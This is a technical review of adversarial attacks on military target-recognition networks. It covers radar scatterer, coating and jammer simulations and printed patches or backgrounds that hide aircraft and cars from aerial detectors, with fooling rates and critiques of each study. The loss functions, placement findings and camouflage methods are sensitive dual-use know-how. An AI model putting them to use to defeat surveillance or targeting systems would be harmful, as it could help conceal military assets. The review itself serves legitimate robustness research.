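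When Peng and colleagues computed three scatterers on one network and tested them on another, the fooling rate fell from 87.2 to 25.7 percent. VGG11 was the best surrogate, with scatterers that fooled the other seven networks on 33.0 percent of images. SqueezeNet was the easiest network to fool, at 35.7 percent. Sparse PGD and SVA both transferred better, so a more plausible shape did not make the perturbation less dependent on the surrogate. The surrogate and target networks were again trained on the same MSTAR images.

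Because SMGAA caps the brightness of its perturbations, its results may understate what an attacker could do. A strong metal reflector can easily outshine a vehicle, and it then dims everything else in the image because software usually rescales to the brightest point. In a smaller test with 100 images, letting one scatterer exceed the vehicle's brightest point by half a decibel raised the average fooling rate from 45.6 to 69.0 percent, and allowing 1.5 decibels raised it to 79.3 percent.

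### Scatterers in the shadow

The attack's success depends heavily on where the scatterers are. In the 100-image test, single scatterers that started on the vehicle or in its shadow fooled the networks on 45.6 percent of images, compared with 20.9 percent for those that started in the background. Peng and colleagues mapped the most effective positions and found them mainly in shadowed areas and along the sides of the vehicle. They suggest that the networks have learned the vehicle's structure and are sensitive to anything that seems to deform it.

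In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), from the University of Southern California and the US Army's research laboratory, objected that a reflector in the shadow would return almost nothing because the radar's pulse does not reach it. This affects a large part of the image, since at MSTAR's test angle of 15 degrees a vehicle 2.5 metres tall casts a shadow about nine metres long on flat ground. The shadow also moves when the vehicle is imaged from another side, but a reflector fixed to the vehicle stays in the same position relative to it.

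The American team created OTSA by adding a term to SMGAA's objective that pulls stray scatterers back onto the vehicle. They tested OTSA with one to three scatterers on 100 images and nine networks, and reported a much higher success rate than SMGAA's. But before the comparison, they deleted every SMGAA scatterer that was off the vehicle, and SMGAA was not designed to keep scatterers on it. The result is therefore better evidence that SMGAA relies on impossible positions than that OTSA is a stronger attack.

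By contrast, *A Physically Realizable Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Target Recognition Model* searches the background for the best places to put scatterers. Combined with a second type of perturbation, these scatterers fooled five networks on about 90 percent of images. This figure does not show how much the scatterers contributed.

The radar's viewing direction also limits these attacks. Extended scatterers fooled the networks on 57.5 percent of images in the NUDT tests, about 35 percentage points more than point-like ones. But under the model's formula, the echo of a scatterer one metre long, roughly the maximum SMGAA allows, falls to zero when the radar is 0.9 degrees to either side of the best direction. An attacker using this most effective type would therefore have to predict the radar's path very precisely. Small errors in position matter too, especially errors in distance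 from the radar, which reduced the fooling rate for A-ConvNet faster than errors along the track did.

### Tighter limits: SAR-AMAE

Two other methods alter the vehicle's existing scattering centres instead of adding new ones. According to Gao and colleagues, one extracts the centres from the image and warps their shape. The other changes the centres until the image differs statistically from the original, without using any particular network. Either change would be hard to make on a real vehicle, because its plates and edges produce the centres.

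SAR-AMAE, the method in *Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* (2026), also confines its perturbation to the vehicle. It outlines the target with a brightness threshold, then adjusts only the position and amplitude of scattering centres inside that outline, keeping the amplitude within the range the radar can record. It searches by differential evolution, which combines promising candidates and keeps those that mislead the network most. The team then simulates the radar echoes to check that the perturbation remains after image formation.

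SAR-AMAE averaged 35.81 percent over ten networks, much less than SMGAA's 53.7 percent with one scatterer or 87.2 percent with three. Some of the gap probably comes from SAR-AMAE's tighter limits, since SMGAA did best when it could use the shadow, which SAR-AMAE excludes. If so, a good part of SMGAA's success came from physically impossible perturbations.

The difference between the two figures doesn't show how much realism weakens an attack, because the experiments differ in several other ways. SMGAA follows gradients, while differential evolution searches by trial and may miss solutions. Search effort alone can affect the result. Peng and colleagues' single-scatterer average was 45.6 percent in the smaller test, which used half as many candidates and 50 rounds, and 53.7 percent in the full one.

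The networks also differ, since SAR-AMAE's ten include transformers and SMGAA's eight do not. In a simulation in *SAR-AE-SFP* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2024), altering a T72's reflecting properties fooled eight convolutional networks on 58 to 100 percent of images but two transformers on only 17 and 31 percent. If transformers also resist added scatterers better, including them would lower SAR-AMAE's average. A proper comparison would run both attacks on the same networks and images and add one limit at a time.

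### The "pseudo-physical" criticism

Ruan and colleagues classify both SMGAA and OTSA as "pseudo-physical". In their 2024 review, they object that the scattering model shapes the perturbation but plays no part in the actual imaging of the target, and that the attack exists only in a two-dimensional image. Cui and colleagues, several of whom co-authored the review, add that these attacks start from a single still image and do not model how the perturbation changes as the target moves.

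SMGAA leaves the vehicle's own echo unchanged, whereas a real reflector on a tank would not only add a spot but also block part of the hull and cast its own shadow. The hull might also block the reflector. Some of the pulse would bounce between the two before returning, and this longer path would create further spots that appear farther from the radar.

Peng and colleagues argue that adding the two images is equivalent to adding the radar signals, because the Fourier transform is linear. This is true of images that still contain phase, but SMGAA adds brightness values, which contain no phase. If the vehicle's echo gives a pixel a brightness of 0.5 and the scatterer's gives it 0.3, SMGAA always gives 0.8. The true value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on whether the echoes reinforce or cancel each other. At a wavelength of about three centimetres, moving the scatterer eight millimetres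 towards the radar is enough to change the brightness from one extreme to the other.

How much this matters depends on the reflector's position. On open ground, a bright reflector interferes only with dim clutter, and the pulse has few nearby surfaces to bounce off, so simple addition is a reasonable approximation. On the hull, interference and extra bounces could change the result considerably, and in the shadow the reflector would receive hardly any of the pulse. The approximation is therefore best in the background, where SMGAA's scatterers were least effective.

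OTSA solves the shadow problem but not the interference problem, because it adds images in the same way. SAR-AMAE comes closer to answering the criticism because it simulates echoes to test whether the chosen perturbation survives radar signal processing. Peng and colleagues left real-world validation to future work, and the American team planned to replace the flat scattering model with a three-dimensional one.

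## Simulations of reflectors, coatings and jammers in the radar's view

A more realistic way to test a physical attack is to change the vehicle or its surroundings in a computer model, calculate the echoes and form the image with a simulated radar. A group at Central South University in Changsha has published such experiments on reflectors and vehicle surfaces since 2023, and other teams have simulated jammers. In many of the experiments, altered surfaces and jamming signals fooled networks on most images, but simply adding a reflector rarely did. None of these teams reports a test with a real radar.

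### From a three-dimensional model to a label

The Central South group's main tool is RaySAR, an open-source program by Stefan Auer that adapts the ray tracing of computer graphics to radar. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers build the vehicle from thousands of flat facets and give each facet numbers that describe how it reflects.
2. They change the scene, for instance by altering those numbers.
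3. The program sends parallel rays into the scene, follows them as they bounce, and calculates the strength of each returning echo and the length of its path.
4. It places each echo in the image according to that length.
5. A trained network names the vehicle. A search program adjusts the change to raise the network's loss, and the cycle starts again at step 3.

Ray tracing models several effects that SMGAA, the scattering-centre attack, leaves out. If a ray bounces twice and travels the distances r₁, r₂ and r₃, its echo appears at a range of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/2, so the simulation automatically produces the extra spots behind a vehicle. A facet that the hull hides from the radar returns no echo.

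The strength of the echoes is less realistic, because RaySAR borrows its formulas from optics. Cui and colleagues give them in the paper on their attack SAR-AE-SFP:

I_s = F_s · (N·H)^(1/F_r)

I_d = F_d · I_sig · (N·L)^(F_b)

I_s is the mirror-like part of the echo, and I_d is the diffuse part, which spreads in all directions. F_s and F_d set their respective strengths. F_r is the surface roughness, F_b is a brightness factor, and I_sig is the strength of the incoming signal. N is the direction the facet faces, L is the direction to the radar, and H is the direction halfway between the incoming and outgoing rays.

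RaySAR also provides no gradients, so Cui and colleagues estimate them by changing a batch of facets slightly, running the simulation again and dividing the change in the loss by the size of the step.

### Passive and active means

Reflectors and coatings are passive, meaning they only redirect or absorb the radar's own pulses. A jammer is active because it transmits. Metasurfaces, which are engineered surfaces whose reflection can change electronically, fall between the two because they transmit nothing but can respond to the pulse that hits them.

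| Means | Effect on the echoes | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reflector | adds a strong echo | bright from some directions only, and cannot remove the vehicle's own echo |
| Coating or other surface change | weakens or redistributes the vehicle's own echo | has to cover the right surfaces, and leaves the vehicle's shadow |
| Metasurface | varies the strength or phase of an echo over time | immature technology |
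| Jammer | adds a signal of controlled strength and phase | needs power and knowledge of the radar, and its transmissions can give it away |

*SAAIPAA* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a study from two Australian universities, describes two simulated attacks that change the phase of echoes. SAR-PeGA looks for the sequence of phase changes that comes closest to a universal perturbation. MIGAA, which shares several authors with SMGAA, switches a metasurface on and off at regular intervals.

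### A reflector by itself does little

In the 2023 workshop paper *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition*, the Central South group used SAR-BagNet to decide where to add scatterers and how large to make them. SAR-BagNet is the network that shows how much each part of an image contributes to the classification. They then used a search to adjust the scatterers' shape, electromagnetic properties and texture. The classifier's accuracy on simulated images fell from 100 to 14.4 percent.

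The 2024 review by Ruan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the workshop paper, contains a table with the same final figure. It breaks the result down for a T72 tank that the network came to mistake for a BMP2:

| Change to the scene | Average score for T72 | Average score for BMP2 | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.975 | 0.024 | – |
| Corner reflector added | 0.852 | 0.148 | 12.2% |
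| Its reflection coefficient changed | 0.727 | 0.273 | 15.6% |
| Its scattering coefficient changed | 0.263 | 0.736 | 72.2% |
| Its surface roughness changed | 0.165 | 0.833 | 85.6% |

All the percentages are multiples of one ninetieth, so the test probably used 90 images. If so, the network misclassified 11 of them with the plain reflector and 77 with the version with altered roughness. The extra bright spot alone changed few labels, and most of the attack's success came from tuning the reflector's surface.

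That tuning may be hard to reproduce with real materials. The names of the coefficients suggest that the group used RaySAR here too. In RaySAR's formula, a higher roughness lowers the exponent, which strengthens the mirror-like echo in every direction except the exact mirror direction, where it stays the same. A real rough surface also spreads its echo more widely, but it returns less in the mirror direction. If the group did use RaySAR, the largest effect in the table depends on one of the simulator's crudest approximations.

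### Making the vehicle's surface resemble the ground

SAR-AE-SFP leaves the surroundings alone and changes the vehicle. Each facet's reflecting strength becomes a mixture of its own value and that of the ground:

F_new = (1 − a) · F_vehicle + a · F_ground

The search chooses a separate value of *a* for each facet, so some parts of the vehicle fade into the background more than others. The team expects this to obscure the shape the network relies on.

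The team also trained its networks on simulated images, one per degree of heading, and the networks classified every test image correctly before the attack. The attack often succeeded on convolutional networks, but not for every vehicle. It fooled ResNet50 on every image of the BRDM2 scout car and on none of the BTR60 personnel carrier. Cui and colleagues suggest that the BTR60's outline and texture are too different from the other vehicles' for a network to confuse them.

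A second experiment contradicts that explanation. Ruan and colleagues report results for SAR-SPA, apparently a close relative of SAR-AE-SFP, since the review compares it with the same kinds of rival attack on nearly the same networks. It did well against the BTR60 and poorly against the ZIL131 truck, which SAR-AE-SFP had usually disguised. These are the fooling rates on ResNet50 for the six vehicles in both tests:

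| Vehicle | SAR-AE-SFP | SAR-SPA |
|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| BRDM2 | 100% | 98.1% |
| BTR60 | 0% | 83.9% |
| T72 | 83.3% | 87.2% |
| ZIL131 | 86.1% | 32.5% |
| ZSU234 | 19.4% | 46.4% |

Both studies simulate the same types of vehicle, so these differences must come largely from the three-dimensional models, the training of the networks or details of the attack. Universal perturbations, which both studies tested for comparison, varied as much in effect. They fooled ResNet50 on at most 14 percent of images of any vehicle in the SAR-AE-SFP test and on an average of 72 percent in the SAR-SPA test. An army therefore couldn't rely on either study to predict which of its vehicles such a coating would protect.

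### SAR-SPA on ten networks

The review's full table averages the fooling rates over seven vehicles. The "random change" column probably refers to random changes to the same surface properties, as in the SAR-AE-SFP study.

| Network | SAR-SPA | Universal perturbation | Patch | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 82.52% | 70.28% | 14.45% | 2.18% |
| ResNet50 | 76.75% | 72.06% | 29.92% | 2.10% |
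| ShuffleNetV2 | 75.64% | 65.87% | 19.88% | 1.95% |
| AlexNet | 74.67% | 52.26% | 30.24% | 5.36% |
| GoogLeNet | 68.25% | 31.98% | 20.04% | 4.01% |
| MobileNetV2 | 65.82% | 60.83% | 19.13% | 2.70% |
| VGG16 | 63.05% | 14.41% | 18.33% | 3.26% |
| InceptionV3 | 59.96% | 46.55% | 35.16% | 3.45% |
| Swin Transformer | 30.99% | 25.91% | 31.14% | 0.95% |
| Vision Transformer | 15.24% | 16.35% | 19.60% | 1.39% |

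The random changes rarely fooled any network, so the success on convolutional networks comes from the search and not just from altering the surface. The table lacks a comparison with an ordinary absorbing coat over the whole vehicle, which might also fool the networks, so it does not show how much a carefully chosen pattern adds to plain radar camouflage.

SAR-SPA fooled the two transformers much less often than the eight convolutional networks. The same had been true of SAR-AE-SFP, partly because its search was short. When Cui and colleagues doubled the number of rounds, its fooling rate for a T72 rose from 30.56 to 55.56 percent on Swin Transformer but stayed at 16.67 percent on Vision Transformer.

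Another attack in the review, SAR-PTAMA, was less successful. It fooled five older convolutional networks on 18 to 34 percent of images, compared with 36 to 61 percent for the simple pixel attack FGSM.

### From altered echoes back to the surface: SAR-PATT

Estimating gradients by repeated simulation is slow. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2024), also from Central South, avoid this in *SAR-PATT* by recording the points from which RaySAR's rays return and using ordinary gradients to find small changes in the points' brightness that fool the network. They then look up the facet each point belongs to and search numerically for the scattering coefficient that would give that facet the desired brightness. Finally, they simulate the altered vehicle to check whether it still fools the network.

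The team attacked a car, a jeep and a van. Changing the points fooled the six networks on an average of 99.02 percent of images of the car, and changing the surface fooled them on an average of 97.87 percent. For the jeep, the average fell from 77.14 percent with the points to 67.02 percent with the surface, and the drop was largest for the van.

Much of this difference comes from the models. The car has the most facets and the jeep the fewest. Each facet can have only one value, so a coarse model cannot reproduce a finely varying pattern. The car's high figure therefore depends on very fine control over its surface, and a real coating would need many small pieces with different properties. Luo and colleagues suggest using absorbing materials for the facets that should be darker and reflectors for those that should be brighter. In future, they want to group the altered facets together to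 make the pattern easier to build.

Altered points computed on one network also fooled others, but success rates varied widely. Points computed on ResNet-50 fooled SqueezeNet on 72.73 percent of images but ShuffleNetV2 on only 3.79 percent. The attack on surfaces transferred similarly.

The training data make these results harder to interpret. The networks distinguished thirteen classes, ten from MSTAR's real radar images and three from the simulator, so they could have learned to recognise the car, jeep and van partly by the look of a simulated image. If they did, the experiment measures how easily an attack disturbs that cue as well as how easily it disguises a vehicle. Testing the attacks on a simulated T72, with a network trained on real T72s, would avoid the problem.

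### Jamming signals

Zhou and colleagues argue that reflectors and metasurfaces protect a target less well in practice because nobody can estimate their scattering accurately enough. A jammer lets the attacker choose the added signal directly. In their simulation, the program reconstructs the vehicle's echoes from an MSTAR image, adds the jammer's signal and forms a new image from the sum. The signals can reinforce or cancel one another because they are added before the image is formed. SMGAA cannot reproduce this effect because it adds brightness values. Differential evolution, the trial-and-error search that SAR-AMAE also uses, adjusts the jamming signal while keeping it fairly weak.

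The table compares its fooling rates with those of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong pixel attacks:

| Network | Simulated jammer | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| SAR-CNN | 99.39% | 77.56% |
| VGG19 | 94.01% | 90.81% |
| MobileNetV2 | 93.79% | 97.25% |
| ResNet50 | 92.20% | 96.37% |
| DenseNet121 | 90.57% | 95.51% |
| Swin Transformer | 71.31% | 99.19% |

The paper gives the jammer's average as 90.88 percent, though the six figures average 90.2 percent. A transformer was again the most resistant to a change that follows radar physics, but AutoAttack made it misclassify almost every image. Its resistance therefore seems to depend on the kind of change, so choosing a transformer would not by itself make a recognition system secure.

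The team also tested the method on radar images of small aircraft such as the Cessna 208 and King Air 350i. The images covered the four combinations of horizontal and vertical polarisation for the waves sent and received. With MobileNetV2, the fooling rate was between 99 and 100 percent in all four.

The search achieved these rates by submitting each candidate image to the network and using the output to choose the next one, which an opponent's radar would not allow. It also needs the radar's imaging parameters. When the team tried the finished images on other networks, the best fooling rate was 75.57 percent.

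The Fudan group's attenuation patch targets an earlier task, detecting objects in a larger scene. The group optimises the patch under an energy limit and applies it through an attenuation step modelled on electronic jamming. The patch was hard to see and made detectors perform worse, and it also affected networks it had not been optimised against. However, the group claims only a strong potential for physical use, so the evidence is weaker than a simulation that adds the jamming signal to the radar echoes.

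A jammer also has to avoid detection. *A scattering feature-enhanced network for SAR deceptive jamming discrimination*, by Pu, Wu and colleagues, presents a network for recognising false targets that a jammer has put into a radar image. *Lightweight discrimination network for non-spoofing active jamming in SAR under low JSR*, by an overlapping team of Wang, Pu and colleagues, covers other kinds of jamming, including signals that are weak compared with the real echoes. A jammer could therefore change a tank's label and still alert the radar's owner to the interference.

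### An Australian test with an unknown viewing angle

Most simulated attacks with reflectors assume that the attacker knows the direction from which the radar will look. The study by Lemeire and colleagues, which the US Air Force's research office helped fund, drops this assumption. Its reflectors face different ways, so that at least one of four is visible from any heading. The search looks for a single arrangement Θ that raises the network's loss on average over N views:

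max (1/N) · Σ L(f(O(S, view n) + O(S̃(Θ), view n)), y)

O stands for the imaging process, S for the original scene, S̃(Θ) for the reflectors, f for the network and y for the true class. The vehicles and the ground come from real MSTAR images, and only the reflectors are simulated. The reflector model includes fifteen paths a pulse can take as it bounces between a reflector's three plates. In earlier laboratory work, such a model agreed closely with measurements.

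The study exists in two versions. The 2025 version calls the method SAAIPAA, and the October 2026 revision renames it SAIPAS, adding "simulated" to the full name of the attack. Several results for A-ConvNet also changed:

| Test | 2025 version | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Four reflectors, direction unknown | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Eight reflectors, direction unknown | 88.3% | 82.2% |
| Four reflectors, search limited to views 90 degrees apart | 52.5% | 37.0% |
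| Viewing direction known exactly | 99.2% | 99.2% |

One result changed by more than 15 percentage points between two versions of the same study, probably in part because the versions use different search algorithms. That is a reason to give little weight to small differences between rival attacks.

In the revision, four reflectors with random positions and orientations fooled the network on only 7.4 percent of images, although they covered the same range of headings. This agrees with the Central South result that an added reflector does little by itself, and shows that the 69.1 percent depends on the search, which requires knowledge of the network. MobileNetV2 was the hardest network to fool, as it had been with SMGAA's scatterers.

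Knowing the viewing direction makes the attack much easier. With one reflector, the fooling rate falls from 99.2 percent when the direction is known exactly to 47.3 percent when the estimate may be off by 45 degrees. The higher figure comes from testing each arrangement on the same image the search used to design it, as many earlier studies did. The 2025 version describes this case as directly comparable with those studies' results. The revision omits any comparison of fooling rates, on the grounds that studies model reflectors so differently that a high rate may only indicate a lack of realism.

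The Australian simulation adds the reflectors' image to the vehicle's without modelling echoes that bounce between hull and reflector or checking whether the hull would hide a reflector from the radar. The team concedes that the simulation may therefore overestimate the range of directions from which the reflectors work. Some of the chosen reflector positions might also block a vehicle's sensors or moving parts.

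### What the simulations leave out

Clutter, the radar echo of the surroundings, matters especially for the work on surfaces. Cui and colleagues suspect that complex networks rely too much on background speckle, so that an altered vehicle confuses them by changing its contrast with the ground. If they are right, the attack's success depends partly on how accurately the simulator renders the ground. Real fields contain bushes, ditches and wet patches, and a coating that matches one of them may stand out against another.

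The simulated brightness values are also uncalibrated, so their relation to the strength of real echoes is unknown. Each facet in RaySAR has a coefficient between 0 and 1, and matching that number to a particular paint or panel requires measurements of materials at the radar's frequency, which Lemeire and colleagues note are scarce. The simulations therefore do not show whether any affordable coating would have the chosen effect.

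Viewing geometry changes from pass to pass, and this affected the attacks even in simulation. Cui and colleagues optimised one set of surface properties for 36 headings and tested it on 360. The fooling rate, averaged over ten networks, was 84.17 percent in the best 60-degree sector and 48.00 percent in the worst. They attribute the difference to the position of the simulated camera, so it may not hold for a real T72. Luo and colleagues found only small changes when they varied the radar's vertical angle by eight degrees. A real aircraft also strays from its planned path. If a vehicle moves relative to its background, its crew would have to realign the reflectors.

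The classifiers may be the largest gap. In the SAR-AE-SFP experiment, the network was trained and tested on images of the same three-dimensional models at neighbouring angles, so its perfect accuracy is unsurprising. A network trained on real images would have learned different features. In the NUDT experiment with paired images, pixel attacks lost about half their success when transferred from simulated to measured images. Attacks on surfaces could lose as much or more, but they could also lose less, since a classifier that performs poorly on real images may be easy to mislead.

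### No published field demonstration

Only a test with a real radar would include all these effects together. In the 2025 version of their study, Lemeire and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on SAR target recognition. Their 2026 revision still describes their own attack as tested only in simulation. The Chinese studies of surfaces and jammers also report simulated results.

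A shortage of radars is unlikely to explain the lack of measured results, since the companies ICEYE and Capella Space together operated 55 radar satellites by June 2025. Cost is a more plausible obstacle, because a convincing test would need suitable vehicles, many passes from different directions, and a control with the same equipment arranged at random. Leaving aside any secret military tests, no one has published a measured fooling rate for any of these attacks, which is one reason to doubt that they are ready for operational use.

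## Experiments on optical satellite and aerial images

Physical tests are much cheaper for optical attacks than for radar attacks because a camera can photograph a printed pattern directly. Initial tests need only a colour printer, a camera and some model aircraft. A team in Xi'an has photographed model aircraft on printed patterns, and an Australian team has filmed real cars from a tall building and a drone. Neither team tested its patterns with a satellite.

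### Labelling a scene and finding an object

A scene classifier gives one label to a whole image, such as "airport" or "farmland". An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. It then drops every box that scores below a set threshold. Many detectors also calculate an objectness score, which estimates whether a box contains any object.

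An attacker can only change a scene classifier's label, but can make a detector miss an object by pushing its score below the threshold, mislabel it, or report an object that is not there. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, list 15 attacks on object detectors for aerial and satellite images and mark none of them as aiming at a particular wrong label. Most are designed to hide objects. The survey also describes a pattern that makes a network detect clouds over a clear scene. If a satellite automatically discarded cloudy images, such a pattern could make it discard a good one.

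Physical tests are much more common for detectors than for classifiers. All 16 attacks on image classifiers in the survey, including several on radar images, exist only as edited images, but seven of the 15 attacks on detectors also have a physical version.

### The Northwestern Polytechnical University benchmark

All but one of the survey's authors work at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. They also compared 43 networks under natural disturbances and deliberate attacks:

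| | Scene classification | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 23 classifiers, including ResNet, MobileNet and Swin Transformer | 20 detectors, including Faster R-CNN and several versions of YOLO |
| Images | AID: 10,000 aerial images from Google Earth in 30 scene classes | DOTA: 2,806 aerial images with 188,282 labelled objects in 15 classes |
| Natural disturbances | four kinds of noise, plus artificial rain, snow and fog, each at five strengths | the same |
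| Attacks | FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM, C&W and AutoAttack | four kinds of patch |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the network, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every classifier to less than 0.05 percent. FGSM was much weaker. Most classifiers still labelled more than half of the images correctly under its smallest perturbation, but most fell below 30 percent accuracy as the perturbation grew. Optical scene classifiers are thus as vulnerable to white-box pixel attacks as the radar classifiers described earlier.

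Perturbations transferred well within a family of networks, for example from ResNet-50 to four other versions of ResNet, but poorly between convolutional networks and transformers. Larger networks generally resisted transferred perturbations better, but size made no difference when the attacker knew the network.

How well a classifier handled bad weather did not predict how well it withstood attack. The transformer Swin-T was the most robust classifier under rain, snow and fog, but no transformer was among the five most robust under PGD attack. Artificial rain, snow and fog harmed detectors less than random noise or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.

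The Debrief's *Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning for Remote Sensing Expose AI’s “Blind Spot”*, a news report on the benchmark, quotes Mei as saying that the goal is more reliable models for environmental monitoring, disaster response and urban planning. It also reports that changing an object's background disrupted recognition more than changing the object itself. That finding is based on photographs of scale models. Mei and colleagues also took part of their detection results from two earlier papers by the same group, so the benchmark does not independently confirm those papers. Its rankings are dated, since all its networks come from 2022 or earlier.

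### A patch that scales with the aircraft

The earlier of the two papers introduced an adaptive patch called AP-PA. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, designed it to hide aircraft from detectors. An adversarial patch covers a small area, but there is no limit on how much it may change the pixels there. A single patch has to work on all aircraft, so it is a universal perturbation confined to a small space. The program computes it in four repeated steps:

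1. It distorts the patch with noise, rotation and changes of size and lighting, to imitate what happens when someone prints and photographs it.
2. It pastes the patch onto or beside every aircraft in a training image. The patch's side is √(r · w · h), where w and h are the width and height of the box around the aircraft and r is a fixed ratio, so large and small aircraft get patches in proportion.
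3. It runs the detector and calculates a loss.
4. It adjusts the patch's colours to lower that loss.

The loss has three parts:

L = average objectness + 2.5 · TV + 0.01 · NPS

Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and keeping it low makes the pattern smooth enough for a camera to capture. The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far each colour is from the nearest printable colour. Earlier patches lowered only the highest objectness score in the image, whereas AP-PA lowers the average over all detected objects, which made the search faster and usually more effective.

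The table shows the average precision that remained after the team pasted patches into images. Average precision combines how many of the aircraft a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. A score of 100 means the detector performed as well as it had on the clean images.

| Detector | Patch on the aircraft | Patch beside the aircraft | Random pattern on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
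| YOLOv2 | 6.3 | 20.7 | 94.2 |
| SSD | 25.1 | 44.6 | 75.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 32.9 | 30.3 | 81.4 |
| YOLOv3 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 95.1 |
| Swin Transformer | 73.6 | 57.9 | 89.1 |
| YOLOv5x | 73.9 | 62.7 | 96.6 |
| YOLOv5n | 83.9 | 39.4 | 94.9 |

The drop of up to 87.86 percentage points reported in the paper's abstract is the difference between the random pattern and the computed patch on YOLOv2. The random pattern is a fair baseline because any patch covers part of the aircraft and makes it harder to recognise. But YOLOv2 was by far the weakest detector. Swin Transformer and YOLOv5x kept more than half of their precision even though the attacker knew everything about them.

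Lian and colleagues then ran two physical tests. In the first, they photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in public aerial images. The detection confidence for some aircraft fell from 1.00 to zero. This test includes the effects of the printer and the camera on the patch, but the aircraft and the ground come from an existing image. In the second, they photographed model aircraft with patches from several angles and distances. They report that the attack worked on most of the aircraft but give no overall rate.

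### A printed background under the aircraft

The group's next attack leaves the aircraft untouched and surrounds it with a printed pattern. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, call this a contextual background attack. They photographed a model aircraft against a black backdrop, extracted its outline with software, and had a program generate the pattern by changing only the pixels outside that outline. They placed the pattern, with a picture of the model at its centre, beside the real aircraft in each training image, so the program had to hide both the model and the real aircraft.

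For the physical test, the team placed 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale on patterns printed with an ordinary colour laser printer. They photographed the scene and ran 20 detectors on the images. The paper does not state the camera's height. Without any pattern, the detectors recognised the models as aircraft, with average confidence ranging from 0.71 to almost 1.

The table gives the average confidence over the 18 aircraft for some of the detectors, with anything below 0.2 counted as no detection. For the middle three columns, the team computed the pattern on the detector they tested. For the last column, they computed it on YOLOv5n and tested it on the other detectors.

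| Detector | No pattern | Adaptive patch on the aircraft | Adaptive patch beside it | Background pattern | Background pattern from YOLOv5n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.996 | 0.246 | 0.929 | 0 | 0.082 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.503 | 0.968 | 0.264 | 0.128 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.867 | 0.889 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.851 | 0.774 | 0.014 | 0.202 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.933 | 0.839 | 0.743 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
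| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.701 | 0.847 | 0.438 | 0 |

When the attacker knew the detector, ten of the 20 detectors found none of the aircraft on the background pattern. The older patches did much worse. A patch beside the aircraft had cut Faster R-CNN's average precision to about 30 percent in edited images, but the detector's confidence in the photographed model aircraft stayed at 0.968. The two measures differ, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that results in edited images do not reliably predict how well a printed pattern will work.

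The background pattern, by contrast, worked better in the photographs than in the edited images. In the edited images, it was often no better than the adaptive patch, probably because the team placed it beside the aircraft. In the photographs, each model aircraft stood on the pattern, which completely surrounded it.

The background pattern also transferred well. Lian and colleagues write that the pattern computed on YOLOv5n pushed average confidence below 0.208 on the other detectors. YOLOv5m is an exception in their full results, at 0.391, but this is still far below its 0.904 without a pattern. On Faster R-CNN and VarifocalNet, the YOLOv5n pattern worked better than the patterns computed on those detectors themselves. The search must therefore have missed better patterns for those two, and a lack of knowledge about the target detector was not the main limit on success.

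The choice of surrogate mattered again. A pattern computed on YOLOv2 hid every aircraft from YOLOv2 but left YOLOv3's confidence at 0.879. According to the team, attacking a weak detector produces a pattern that is only strong enough to fool that detector, not a better one.

As a control, the team printed adaptive patches with the same size and position as the background pattern. These hardly changed the detections, which suggests that the particular pattern matters and that not just any busy background would have confused the detectors. The team also varied the lighting and viewing angle and reports that all the aircraft stayed hidden, but gives no measurements for how far the angle could change.

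These results fit the evidence from radar that networks rely heavily on an object's surroundings, which for an aircraft are usually plain concrete or grass. But eighteen aircraft is a small sample, and the same group designed the attack, chose the competing attacks and ran the tests. Lian, Mei and others have since extended the approach in *Attack anything*, a 2024 paper on universal background attacks. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) cites that paper.

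### Attacks that imitate weather

An attack that resembles rain, snow or fog would arouse less suspicion than a brightly coloured pattern under an aircraft, which any analyst viewing the image would notice. In 2023, Tang and colleagues published *Natural weather-style black-box adversarial attacks against optical aerial detectors* in a leading remote-sensing journal. *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (2024) cites it among attacks that need no access to the network's internals.

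In the Xi'an benchmark, which provides a baseline for weather-style attacks, artificial rain, snow and fog did relatively little harm to the 20 detectors. An attacker would therefore have to find a particular arrangement of drops, flakes or haze that the detector handles badly. That arrangement is easy to edit into an image, but nobody can shape real fog over an airfield to match it. Weather-style attacks on aerial detectors are therefore more useful for finding a detector's weak spots than for camouflage.

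*fakeWeather*, a 2022 paper by Marchisio and colleagues, imitates weather conditions on the camera lens of an autonomous system. Such an attack is more practical against a driverless car than a reconnaissance satellite, because an attacker may be able to reach the car's lens but could hardly reach the satellite's.

### Three real cars in Australia

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues from the University of Adelaide and the University of South Australia used full-sized objects. They tried to hide three cars from a YOLOv3 detector, which they had trained to find cars in overhead images. They knew every detail of the detector.

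The team tested two designs, both printed on coated paper. One was a sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres on the car's roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, placed on the ground around the car so that a driver could park inside them. The loss function was similar to AP-PA's, but it lowered only the highest objectness score.

The team filmed a side street from a tall building and a car park from a drone. The images from which they computed the patches came from heights of 40 metres in the street and 60 metres over the car park, and the test videos show the same two places. The table gives each car's average objectness score with the patch, as a percentage of its score without one:

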